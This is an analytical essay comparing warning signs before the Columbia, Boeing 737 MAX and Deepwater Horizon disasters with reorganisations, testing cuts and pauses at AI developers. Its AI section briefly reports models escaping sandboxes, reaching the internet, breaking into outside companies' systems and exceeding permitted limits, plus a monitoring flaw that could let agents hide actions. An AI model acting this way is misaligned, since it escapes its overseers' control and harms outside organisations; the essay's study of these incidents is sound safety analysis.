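In March 1995 a committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early space flight, called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommended that a single company run shuttle operations with much less NASA oversight. Two months later the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress had set up after three astronauts died in the Apollo 1 fire, replied that this view of the shuttle "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". At the Kennedy Space Center, a NASA team and a contractor's team had been checking each other's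 work on the shuttle. In August José Garcia, a senior engineer there, wrote to President Clinton that the plan to remove this check was the biggest threat to crews since Challenger.

NASA's leaders also moved management of the programme from headquarters to the Johnson Space Center, where it had been before Challenger. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the programme at headquarters, opposed the move on safety grounds, lost the argument and resigned.

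On October 1, 1996, NASA signed the operations contract with United Space Alliance, a company that Lockheed Martin and Rockwell owned equally. Boeing acquired Rockwell's half that December. The company could earn a performance fee only if it met a series of safety conditions, but it could also keep 35% of whatever it saved. NASA dropped tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections. It replaced "oversight" with "insight", which meant following the contractor's work mainly through reviews and performance measures. Experienced NASA engineers changed jobs, and less experienced ones took over the monitoring.

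### Four reviews of NASA's safety organisation

The outside reviewers who wrote before Columbia was lost, and so without hindsight, did not all agree.

After Challenger, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority across the agency, independent of the programmes it checked. NASA created an office at headquarters in July 1986 but did not give it that authority. In a 1990 audit, the General Accounting Office complained that safety staff at the field centres depended on the activities they oversaw for funding. According to the audit, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board quoted it, most of NASA's safety managers believed that central funding would make them independent.

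In November 1996, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel judged the contract favourably, only 18 months after it had warned of complacency. The panel may have found the contract better than it had feared, but NASA had signed it just the month before, so few of its effects could have appeared yet.

By 1999 the shuttle had had several close calls, and NASA asked the Shuttle Independent Assessment Team to review its maintenance and subsystems. The team concluded that the programme was wrongly using past success to justify accepting more risk, and that the wish to cut costs was weakening its ability to manage risk. Managers were telling staff to spend less and use fewer people while the space station required more flights. Concerns from the workshop floor did not reliably reach supervisors. The team also found that NASA's safety organisation was not independent enough.

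NASA formed another team to act on the recommendations. In early 2000, after further studies, it decided that the staff cuts had gone too far, stopped them short of the target and announced that its human space flight centres would hire several hundred people.

The last review, in 2002, studied how NASA might open shuttle work to competition, but its 14-member task force also raised safety concerns. NASA still had no independent body with the power to stop a launch, so the task force proposed a system of "three keys" for certifying that a shuttle was ready to fly, held by NASA, the contractor and an independent safety body. The third key was still not in place when Columbia launched in January 2003.

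Three of these four reviews documented the same weakness, and NASA's leaders received all of them. They pass the first two tests for a warning sign, but the third is a problem. Between the return to flight in 1988 and the loss of Columbia, the shuttle flew 87 missions safely under a safety organisation that lacked independence. A condition present on every flight cannot show which flight will fail. At most, NASA could have learned from the reviews that every flight was somewhat riskier than necessary, which was a reason to change the funding but no particular reason to stop Columbia.

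Other forecasters came closer to predicting the accident by using statistics. In 1989 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, reported that estimates of the shuttle's reliability ranged from 97% to 99%. It calculated that at 98%, NASA had an even chance of losing an orbiter within 34 flights. In 1990 a White House committee under the aerospace executive Norman Augustine warned that NASA would probably lose another shuttle before it finished the planned space station, and the station was still unfinished when Columbia broke up. The 98% figure was, if anything, a little pessimistic, since it implied about a 17% chance of the 87 safe missions in a row that preceded the accident. But both forecasts were based on how often launches fail and required no knowledge of NASA's reporting lines.

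The 1999 warning about past success was probably the most useful of the findings about the organisation. A manager could have used it in any meeting about a known fault to ask whether the case for flying rested only on the survival of earlier flights, as NASA's did for foam.

### BP's reorganisations and its regulator

BP had more reason than most companies to expect a serious accident. In March 2005 an explosion at its refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. Investigators criticised cost-cutting there and found that BP had focused more on preventing everyday injuries, such as falls, than on preventing fires and explosions.

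Tony Hayward, who became BP's chief executive in 2007, promised to concentrate on safety. The company introduced a common system for managing its operations, and also removed layers of management and cut thousands of jobs. In early 2010 it separated engineering from operations in its Gulf of Mexico drilling organisation, so the engineers who designed a well and the managers who directed the drilling no longer reported to the same people. The change left at least one manager on the Macondo well unsure of his authority.

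The timing of BP's reorganisation is a stronger warning sign than the reorganisation itself, because BP was changing responsibilities while its staff were trying to finish a difficult well. The decision to reorganise is hard to treat as a warning, since almost any company would do so after 15 deaths, and investigators would have criticised BP more severely if it had changed nothing.

The regulator's conflict of interest was much older. From 1982 the Minerals Management Service leased areas of seabed to oil companies, collected the government's offshore oil revenue, which came to billions of dollars a year, and supervised drilling safety. The national commission on the spill concluded that revenue had taken priority over safety, and that the agency lacked the staff and expertise to supervise deepwater drilling properly. The Interior Secretary ordered the agency split up in May 2010, a month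 after the blowout.

Britain and Norway had already separated safety regulation from the licensing of oilfields. The commission reported that between 2004 and 2009 offshore workers' death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. This comparison is better evidence than a critical account of one agency, but it covers all deaths at work, not only blowouts. European regulators also differed in other ways, such as requiring companies to show in advance that an installation was safe.

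### How often the same changes end well

Companies around the world announce tens of thousands of mergers and acquisitions every year. In American aerospace, Northrop bought Grumman in 1994, and Lockheed and Martin Marietta merged in 1995. Staff cuts and reorganisations are even more common. Hardly any of these changes precede a disaster, so a merger or a round of redundancies can raise the estimated chance of one only slightly. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board accepted that turbulence does not necessarily harm an organisation's performance and sometimes accompanies useful change.

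A check's loss of independence is a more specific signal, because it shows which mistakes could now get through. Boeing's ARs, NASA's safety offices and the Minerals Management Service all depended in some way on the activity they were checking. The Columbia board studied organisations that manage dangerous technology well, including the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, which gives technical safety staff strong independent authority. These examples give the board's argument only limited support, because choosing organisations for their success is open to the same objection as choosing them for their failure. The board also did not count how many organisations had operated safely for decades with checkers that were not independent.

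### Reorganisations at AI developers

NASA's long decline in money and staff has no counterpart at the leading AI companies, which are growing very fast. *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO* (Goel, 2026) reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rose from $1.4 billion in 2025 to $17 billion in 2026. Delegation has a partial counterpart. AI releases need no official approval that could be delegated, but the developer's employees still carry out most of the checks on which a release depends.

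Changes in who supervises those employees are a close counterpart, and OpenAI has made several. In May 2024 it dissolved its Superalignment team, which it had created less than a year earlier to find ways to control AI systems more capable than people. Both of the team's leaders had just resigned, and one of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its research groups. That October it also disbanded a team that advised on how ready the company and the world were for much more capable AI.

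A larger change followed in July 2026, when Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the new Vice President of Research and Safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving after two years in the post. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

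Then in August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm and designed ways to contain them. The change reportedly came at the end of July, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed the report and OpenAI's explanation that it was streamlining before a stock listing. OpenAI then denied disbanding the team, but the newspaper did not withdraw its story. OpenAI said that separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

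Both sides agree that senior staff in different groups are now responsible for different risks. Constantin objected that no single team sees all of the risks any more, while OpenAI says that Jain does. An outsider cannot settle this from an organisation chart. It would be more useful to know whether Jain can delay a release when the head of research disagrees, which is much the same question the 2002 task force asked about NASA.

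There are good arguments for putting safety staff close to research. The people who train a model may be able to correct a fault that a separate team would find only just before release. OpenAI also often reorganises teams outside safety. In November 2026 it disbanded its robotics team and moved the researchers into Chen's group, saying that this would speed up their work, according to UA.News' *OpenAI disbands standalone robotics team*. It had already closed one robotics team in 2020 and started another in 2024. A raw count of dissolved safety teams would therefore overstate the warning, since some of those changes probably reflect how OpenAI manages all its teams.

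### Pledges, ownership and stock listings

OpenAI has changed its ownership as well as its teams. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit and in 2019 added a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns. In October 2025 it removed the cap and turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. OpenAI said a more conventional structure would help it raise the very large sums it needed. Investors gained influence, but the nonprofit kept formal control through its power to appoint the company's directors, along with a stake of about a quarter. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change after negotiating conditions, some of them on safety.

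Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer necessarily pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It reasoned that one company's pause does little good if less careful developers carry on. It promised instead to report regularly on the risks of its models and to publish plans for improving its safeguards.

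The argument is reasonable and may be right, but it makes a company's limits depend on its rivals' behaviour, so they are weakest when competition is strongest. The rewrite resembles normalization of deviance in that a limit moved before anything very bad had happened. However, anyone can compare the two versions of Anthropic's policy, whereas NASA's acceptable amount of O-ring damage shifted through a series of technical decisions that few outsiders saw. As a warning sign, the rewrite easily passes the test of a dated record. It does much less well on the third test, because only a few developers have such policies and none has a long enough record to show which kind works.

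Stock listings could add financial pressure. Anthropic (2026) announced on October 26 that it had filed to sell shares to the public, and trading began on November 19. The company and some existing shareholders raised $81.3 billion, and investors valued it at about $1.75 trillion by the end of that day, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. OpenAI had not yet listed, although Gulf News' *Anthropic targets $1.3 trillion valuation in potentially record-breaking IPO* had described its debut as the likely next step.

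On the first day Anthropic's shares traded, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise is strong but looser than the written commitment Anthropic had dropped nine months earlier, because it lets the company decide when it is confident enough.

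The voting rules give the promise some support. Anthropic's seven founders kept just over half the votes, Goel reported, so outside shareholders cannot outvote them. Boeing's managers had no such protection. But Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing capacity, and must make many of those payments even if demand falls short. It therefore needs new products to sell, whoever holds the votes.

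A stock market listing alone is very weak evidence about a company's safety. Google and Meta have had public shareholders for many years, and Boeing had them long before it merged with McDonnell Douglas. A listing does help anyone looking for warning signs, because a listed company has to publish dated accounts and describe its main risks to investors. Anthropic already warns in its filing that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or even existential risks if companies do not develop it responsibly.

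## Schedule pressure

Engineers mostly experience financial pressure as deadlines. Almost every project has a deadline, so a deadline alone is not a warning sign. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board even remarked that aggressive schedules are often a sign of a healthy institution.

Schedule pressure is a warning sign when it lowers the standard of proof for going ahead. Managers with an ordinary deadline decide in advance what evidence they need, and they move the date or drop part of the work if that evidence isn't ready. Under schedule pressure, they keep the date and accept weaker evidence, often without noticing. In the worst case, they require proof that going ahead is unsafe instead of proof that it is safe, as the presidential commission on Challenger found NASA had done with a contractor.

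Tests are especially vulnerable to schedule pressure because they usually come last. Suppose a 100-day plan reserves the final 20 days for testing. If the earlier work runs 15 days late and nobody moves the end date, that fairly small delay uses up three-quarters of the testing time.

### The countdown clock and the Renton factory

Boeing launched the 737 MAX under intense financial pressure to compete with Airbus's more efficient A320neo, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In 2012 the programme's managers put countdown clocks in the conference room where they held performance reviews and technical review boards. The clocks counted down to switching on the first aircraft's power and to its first flight.

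Keith Leverkuhn, the programme's general manager, told the committee's staff that he had wanted the clocks to generate excitement. He also said that "the value of a day" was one of the programme's mantras, but that the work had to be thorough. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, remembered the clocks as a way to keep everyone on schedule.

The clocks are weak evidence, because many successful teams count down to a launch. They had also already reached zero when Teal approved the more powerful version of MCAS, about two months after the 737 MAX first flew on January 30, 2016. But they do show that senior managers wanted people to keep the schedule in mind while discussing technical problems.

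In an April 2018 email, an employee working on Boeing's 737 MAX flight simulators complained that the schedule "simply did not permit for any corrective actions". A schedule like that leaves no room for a failed test. Boeing later said that all its MAX simulators worked effectively and that the messages about them dated from early in their service.

The pressure continued after the FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, raised production from 42 aircraft a month in 2014, already a record, to 47 in 2017 and 52 in 2018. Boeing planned 57 a month for 2019 but never reached that rate. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each 737 MAX. At 52 a month, stopping the factory for a day would have delayed roughly $20 million to $26 million in profit.

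On June 9, 2018, Edward Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's Renton factory and a retired Navy captain, emailed Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 programme. Pierson wrote that 38 unfinished aircraft stood outside the factory, and that fatigue and schedule pressure were leading workers to bypass established procedures, deliberately or not. He said he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft, and recommended shutting down production temporarily so that staff could finish the waiting aircraft safely.

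Campbell answered early the next morning. He agreed that people should not come to work tired and said managers would keep reminding everyone that quality came before schedule. The two men did not meet until July 18. Pierson later testified that he told Campbell the military would halt operations in such conditions, and that Campbell replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. The emails survive, but Pierson's testimony is the only source for Campbell's remark.

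Boeing did not slow production, and Pierson retired early in August. The Seattle Times reported that the factory was about 26,600 assembly tasks behind schedule on August 30 and about 31,000 a week later. Some groups of workers had asked about a pause, but managers told them it was impossible because of the effect on suppliers, airlines and Boeing's share price, according to the newspaper.

After the Lion Air crash, Pierson wrote to Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, and a company lawyer called him. In February 2019 he wrote to every member of the board, but none replied. A second 737 MAX crashed less than three weeks later. Muilenburg told Congress that Boeing had added quality checks in response to Pierson's concerns but had not changed the production rate.

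Pierson's email passes the first two tests for a warning sign, because he wrote it before the crashes and sent it to someone with the power to act. But he warned of a different failure. He feared that tired workers would build defects into aircraft, whereas MCAS was dangerous even on an aircraft assembled perfectly at Renton. The committee found no evidence that the production problems he described had contributed to either crash. Pierson had no part in the design and did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor.

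A failure of the kind Pierson described happened in January 2024, when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that workers at Renton had opened the panel for a repair and that the aircraft left the factory with four bolts missing. The accident makes Pierson's concern harder to dismiss as general unease, but it came more than five years after his email and does not prove that he was right about 2018.

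### NASA's fixed date

NASA's schedule pressure centered on February 19, 2004, the planned launch date of Node 2, a section that would complete the American core of the International Space Station. In 2001 the station was late and over budget, and NASA needed to regain the confidence of the White House and Congress. To save money, it planned for no more than four shuttle flights to the station a year, and fitting the remaining work into that limit put the Node 2 launch on that date. By all accounts the date was realistic at first, and managers assumed they could move it if necessary.

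NASA managers came to treat the Node 2 launch date as immovable. Every month, the shuttle and station programme managers briefed NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe. Typically, more than half of their slides covered how many days of schedule margin remained before the launch. Headquarters also sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. Employees found it funny because they did not think NASA could meet the date.

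In the summer of 2002, technical problems grounded the shuttle fleet. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought NASA had handled those problems well, but the stoppage used up time. In September, managers delayed several earlier flights but kept the launch date for Node 2, so NASA had to prepare and launch ten flights in less than 16 months. To recover time, managers planned work over the holidays, approved a third shift, and skipped or deferred some tests they had previously called requirements.

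The best evidence of schedule pressure in the board's account is a slide from December 2002. It listed February 19, 2004 as the target date for launching Node 2, but in it shuttle and station managers told O'Keefe that the launch would most probably happen between March 19 and April 19. Managers were therefore accepting extra risk to meet a date they thought they would probably miss.

After the accident, some senior managers told the board that there had been no undue pressure, while many employees said there had. The board sided with the employees. The slide also supports their account, and managers drew it up the month before Columbia's launch, whereas both groups spoke in hindsight.

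The date's effect on Columbia is less clear. Columbia was not flying to the station, although NASA planned to convert it for station flights as soon as it returned. Seven flight controllers worked on the mission without current certification, and the board suspected that busy managers had either accepted this or not noticed. In October 2002 the programme had treated a foam strike on another shuttle as less serious than earlier ones, and gave staff until after the next launch to explain it. When foam hit Columbia, Linda Ham, who led the mission management team, asked about it mostly because it might delay the following flight. The board wrote only that the date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the two strikes, and the evidence probably supports no stronger claim.

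### The late well

Schedule pressure at Macondo came from the daily cost of drilling rather than a single deadline. BP had planned to drill the well in 51 days for about $96 million, according to the national commission on the spill. Hurricane damage forced the first rig off the well, and Deepwater Horizon took over early in 2010. The blowout on April 20 came on the rig's 80th day there. BP paid Transocean about $500,000 a day for the rig and about the same amount to contractors, so each extra day cost about $1 million.

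The joint federal inquiry found that BP had planned to move the rig to another well by March 8. When the Macondo well blew out, the rig was 43 days late and the well was more than $58 million over budget, largely because of the delay.

BP's staff had all these figures, so they knew the work was late. What difference the delay made is harder to show. The commission's chief counsel, Fred Bartlit, said in November 2010 that his team had not found anyone who had consciously chosen money over safety. Schedule pressure could still have played a part, because a person who knows that another test will take hours of rig time may be quicker to accept an explanation that makes the test unnecessary. But the same knowledge could also lead to a sensible decision, and budget figures do not show which happened.

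The delay and the daily cost don't distinguish Macondo from sound wells either. Every oil company that leases a deepwater rig pays by the day, and exploratory wells often run late because nobody knows exactly what the drill will meet. The daily cost explains why people might want to hurry, but an investigator still has to find a decision where they asked for less evidence than usual.

### Which deadlines are a warning

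A fast pace alone is a poor warning sign. Ten flights in 16 months is 7.5 a year, and the shuttle flew seven or eight times every year from 1992 to 1997 without losing a crew. But NASA had since cut the shuttle's workforce heavily, and in the months after Columbia's flight it expected to have only two orbiters available for the space station. The same pace demanded much more of the remaining people and equipment.

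A more useful sign is a launch date that does not move when the tests it depends on are delayed. Either the tests were unnecessary, which managers should be able to explain, or managers have agreed to proceed knowing less than they had planned. The December 2002 slide shows a related sign, a target that managers keep after they have stopped expecting to meet it.

NASA's InSight mission to Mars provides a contrast. It was due to launch in March 2016, and its deadline was far stricter than the one for Node 2 because Earth and Mars are in suitable positions only about every 26 months. But the vacuum container of its main instrument kept leaking in tests, so NASA called off the launch in December 2015 and waited more than two years. The spacecraft landed successfully in 2018.

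InSight is only one case, and many programmes with slipping tests and fixed launch dates probably end well, because most products have no fatal flaw for the missing tests to find. Still, this pattern should be a better warning sign than lateness or a countdown clock, because it shows that managers went without evidence they had wanted. It is also easy to check by comparing two successive versions of a project plan.

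### Testing time at AI developers

AI developers also face competitors and launch dates, and the clearest reports of a developer keeping its launch date while shortening testing are about OpenAI. The company released GPT-4o in May 2024, presenting it one day before Google's annual developer conference. That July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had pressed its safety staff to finish testing the model in one week. One person told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

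In April 2025, OpenAI staff and outside testers told the Financial Times that the time they were given to evaluate the company's newest models had shrunk from months to days. OpenAI had spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Some testers had less than a week to test o3, which was about to be released. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

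OpenAI said that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. This defence is partly valid, because a computer can give a model thousands of tasks at once, so a shorter testing period need not mean fewer tests. But people still need time to invent new attacks, read through what the model did, and investigate strange results. Running last year's tests faster will not reveal a fault that takes an expert two months to discover.

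Competition between AI developers also affected their written safety standards. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety policy so that it could adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would announce any adjustment. Boeing faced competition from the Airbus A320neo, but the FAA's requirements for Boeing did not depend on how safe Airbus's aircraft were.

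The reports from 2024 and 2025 describe schedule pressure at AI developers that closely resembles the earlier cases. They give dates and record the more useful warning sign, a launch that stayed on time while testing shrank. But their evidence is weaker because it comes largely from unnamed people, whereas investigators of Boeing and NASA could read the emails and slides. No known catastrophe resulted from the short testing of GPT-4o or o3.

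### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026, which a company would not do if its schedule overrode everything else. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August the company paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Later that month, OpenAI was still holding back some work on its models and delaying the release of its next one, Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

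OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its own restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it fixed the weaknesses, tightened its monitoring and restricted internet access before resuming training on October 1.

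That makes the pause look worthwhile, and also shows what OpenAI had not known while training at full speed. OpenAI itself decided to restart, and announced the restart only on October 23. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had reported on a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

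Anthropic also paused some work. It announced on August 31 that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended for several weeks its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' real systems during badly configured tests.

These pauses show that AI developers do sometimes stop, but they are limited evidence about schedule pressure. NASA also grounded its fleet in 2002 and dealt properly with the fault, then tried to recover the lost days because the Node 2 date had not moved. A pause relieves the pressure only if later dates move too. OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped only after their models had reached systems outside the companies' control, when outsiders were paying attention. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena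 in the same week that the company published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack. Airlines and regulators also grounded the 737 MAX once the danger was public.

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the model's planned October release because it had not reliably stayed within what it was permitted to do in internal tests. A test result changed the launch date before any customer had the model, as the leaking instrument did for InSight. But this is a single case, and it came after a summer of embarrassing incidents. It will be harder to delay a release over an ambiguous result in a month without incidents, when a competitor is about to launch.

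## Shortcuts that saved money or time

Shortcuts are easier to trace than schedule pressure, which acts on a whole programme. A shortcut is a specific decision to omit or weaken a safeguard, such as a test, a backup or an outside review, and somebody usually has to write it down in a budget, an email or a request to the regulator. Putting off an inspection also counts, as when Transocean put off inspecting Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer.

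These records often show what a team gave up but not why. A motive of saving money or time is documented if people wrote it down when they made the decision, and inferred if someone noticed afterwards that the decision saved money or time. The inference is weak because safeguards nearly always require money or time, so leaving one out saves some whatever the reason.

### Boeing's training target

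In July 2012 an internal Boeing presentation showed that the 737 MAX programme had cut 2,000 hours from regression testing of the aircraft's avionics, or electronic systems, to lower costs, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Regression testing repeats earlier tests after a change to check that everything still works. Boeing also considered cutting 3,000 hours of flight-test support and 8,000 hours on its engineering simulator, but the committee did not report that Boeing made those cuts.

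The 2,000 hours amount to about one person's working year. Without the total testing hours, nobody can tell whether that was a large part of the testing. The motive for the shortcut is documented, but nothing links the missing hours to MCAS, so there is no documented harm.

The goal of avoiding simulator training influenced the design more. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX after a computer course, which the FAA calls Level B training. It had agreed to cut the price of each aircraft it sold to Southwest Airlines by $1 million if the FAA required simulator sessions. Airlines like to save on training, and Airbus also advertises how little pilots of its aircraft need to relearn. But the goal gave Boeing's managers a reason to reject any new cockpit feature that pilots would have to practise using, even one that made the aircraft safer.

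One such feature was synthetic airspeed. An aircraft normally measures its speed from air pressure, using small tubes on the nose. A synthetic system gives pilots a backup if the tubes fail, by estimating the speed from other data, including satellite positioning and the angle of attack. Boeing's 787 already had one. When an employee raised the idea for the MAX in February 2013, a technical pilot replied that making it standard would "likely jeopardize" the training target. In March 2014 an internal Boeing document recommended synthetic airspeed as one of eight changes to prevent pilots from losing control of Boeing aircraft.

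Boeing did not install the synthetic airspeed system. An engineer later complained internally that managers had rejected the idea three times because of cost and training, the Seattle Times and the New York Times reported in 2019. An email from the time documents the concern about training, but the evidence about cost comes mainly from this complaint, which was made after the crashes. The system might have helped the Lion Air pilots. It relies partly on the AOA sensors, so they could have learned from losing the synthetic reading that a sensor had failed. But the Ethiopian crew correctly identified the problem without the system and still crashed.

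Boeing also avoided installing a modern crew-alerting system, which displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. Such systems had been common on new types of airliner since 1982. In July 2012, the FAA decided that the MAX had changed enough that it had to meet current rules, but the rules allowed exceptions where compliance was impractical. Boeing staff had warned in a presentation the month before that full compliance would mean "considerable program cost and schedule risk" and more pilot training. Staff planned to argue that the cost was out of proportion to the gain in safety, and wanted the finance department's help with "how to structure our cost story".

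The FAA granted the exception. Boeing was entitled to ask for it, and a familiar cockpit helps pilots who fly both versions of an aircraft. But the presentation suggests that staff settled on the conclusion before working out the figures. Some experts believe that a modern alerting system would have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes.

Boeing employees met in 2013 to discuss how to describe MCAS, and an email of June 7 summarised the result. Emphasising that MCAS was "a new function" might lead to "a greater certification and training impact", so they would call it an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system that also moved the stabilizer. An AR, who was supposed to act for the FAA, agreed. Another Boeing record of the discussion listed cost as a concern.

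The minutes show that employees chose their words partly to limit scrutiny, though Boeing can reasonably say that MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system and that it told the FAA about MCAS. The description was also less misleading in 2013 than after Boeing made MCAS much more powerful in 2016. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification that would activate only in limited conditions, so FAA engineers did not review it in detail. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded that a fuller review would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the tail surface that pilots move with the control column.

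In January 2020, after pilots used the wrong emergency procedures in simulator tests, Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. It had the evidence much earlier to question its target of avoiding that training. Wanting to save on training is too common to be a warning sign by itself, but a manager could have noticed that Boeing kept citing this target as a reason to reject safety features.

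### Nine decisions at Macondo

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling listed nine decisions that increased the risk of a blowout even though a safer alternative was available. Seven of the decisions saved time, Mother Jones (2011) reported.

| Decision | Did it save time? | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Not waiting for more centralizers of the preferred design | Yes | BP on shore |
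| Not waiting for the last cement stability test, or changing the cement | Yes | Halliburton, perhaps with BP, on shore |
| Not running a cement evaluation log | Yes | BP on shore |
| Using leftover materials to separate the mud from the seawater | Yes | BP on shore |
| Removing mud before setting a second cement plug | Unclear | BP on shore |
| Setting that plug unusually deep | Unclear | BP on shore, with the regulator's approval |
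| Not adding more physical barriers | Yes | BP on shore |
| Not investigating strange pressure-test results further | Yes | BP, perhaps with Transocean, on the rig |
| Doing other work while removing the mud | Yes | Transocean, perhaps with BP, on the rig |

The best documented of these decisions is the disputed one about centralizers. These devices hold the casing, the steel pipe lining the well, in the middle of the hole. If the pipe lies to one side, cement flows up the wider gap and may leave mud behind in the narrower one. Oil and gas can then escape through the mud.

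BP's original design called for at least 16 centralizers, but its supplier had only six of the kind that screw into the pipe. On April 15, 2010, Halliburton engineer Jesse Gagliano ran a computer model, which indicated that six would not be enough. BP's Gregory Walz got permission to order 15 more, and a helicopter took them to the rig. With 21 centralizers, the model predicted a less severe problem.

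The new centralizers differed from the design Walz had expected. They slid onto the pipe, and separate collars held them in place. John Guide, who led BP's well team, distrusted this type because pieces could come loose or catch on other equipment as the crew lowered the pipe. He objected that the 15 centralizers would add 45 such pieces and that "it will take 10 hrs to install them". The well cost about $1 million a day, so ten hours would cost roughly $400,000. Another BP engineer wrote that the team would "probably be fine" without them, and BP used only six centralizers.

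Guide's email shows that he considered time, but he also gave a serious technical reason, and the email does not show which mattered more to him. The commission criticized BP for not waiting for centralizers of the right design, which would have met his objection but taken longer. Investigators did not establish that the missing centralizers made the cement fail.

BP had already arranged a cement evaluation log, a test in which technicians lower instruments into the well and send sound through the casing. The casing responds differently depending on how much cement surrounds it and how well the cement has bonded. A team from the contractor Schlumberger was waiting on the rig to run the test, but at 7:30 on the morning of April 20, BP's staff decided that the cementing had gone well enough to send the team home.

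In June 2010, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce wrote to BP that the cement bond log would have cost about $128,000, while cancelling it cost about $10,000. A Halliburton executive had estimated that the log would take 9 to 12 hours. That much rig time was worth roughly $375,000 to $500,000, so it would have cost more than the log itself.

BP's staff followed a decision tree drawn up beforehand, under which the log was needed mainly if fluid leaked into the rock during cementing, and they had seen no such losses. The log might also have missed the fault, because it works best once cement has fully hardened and cannot be used to examine the cement inside the bottom of the casing. Saving money is a plausible motive for skipping the log, but it is still an inference.

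### The dispute over motive

The Energy and Commerce committee wrote that BP "appears to have made multiple decisions for economic reasons". The campaign group Oil Change International quoted the passage in *Time after time it appears that BP made decisions*.

One of the committee's examples shows how such reasoning can mislead. BP lined the well with a single long string of casing, although a shorter section called a liner would have been easier to cement. The liner would have cost $7 million to $10 million more. BP's engineers had switched to the liner when early modelling suggested that they could not cement the long string reliably, but they switched back after an in-house expert corrected the figures in the model. The liner was also more complicated and, in theory, more likely to leak over the life of the well. The national commission did not include the choice in its table, despite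 the large saving.

The commission seemed to change its mind about motive. Bartlit, its chief counsel, had said that his team found no conscious choice of money over safety. After criticism, the commission said it had not meant that the companies never sacrificed safety to save money, according to Claims Journal's *White House Oil Spill Report* (2011). An early version of the table then leaked, listing 11 decisions, most of them by BP's staff on shore, according to City A.M.'s *BP put speed ahead of safety, says US report*. The final report shortened the list to nine and left motive open, concluding that the decisions had clearly saved significant time and money, "whether purposeful or not".

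These statements conflict less than the headlines suggested. Bartlit was talking about conscious choices, and people on the rig had a strong reason not to risk their own lives. Most of the people who made the decisions in the table were on shore, where their own lives were not at risk. But they could have taken the quicker option without weighing money against safety if nobody had worked out how much risk it added. The commission believed this had happened. It blamed the disaster on a failure of management, in which no one considered the risk when making decisions, according to *Commission won't be last word on Gulf oil spill* (2011).

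### When each decision is defensible

William Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, said the pattern of decisions had convinced its members that there was a large problem. Jack Gerard, president of the American Petroleum Institute, replied that the industry had drilled more than 42,000 wells in the Gulf of Mexico over 65 years and that this was the first such incident, according to KUNC's *Panel Spreads Blame for BP Oil Rig Explosion* (2011).

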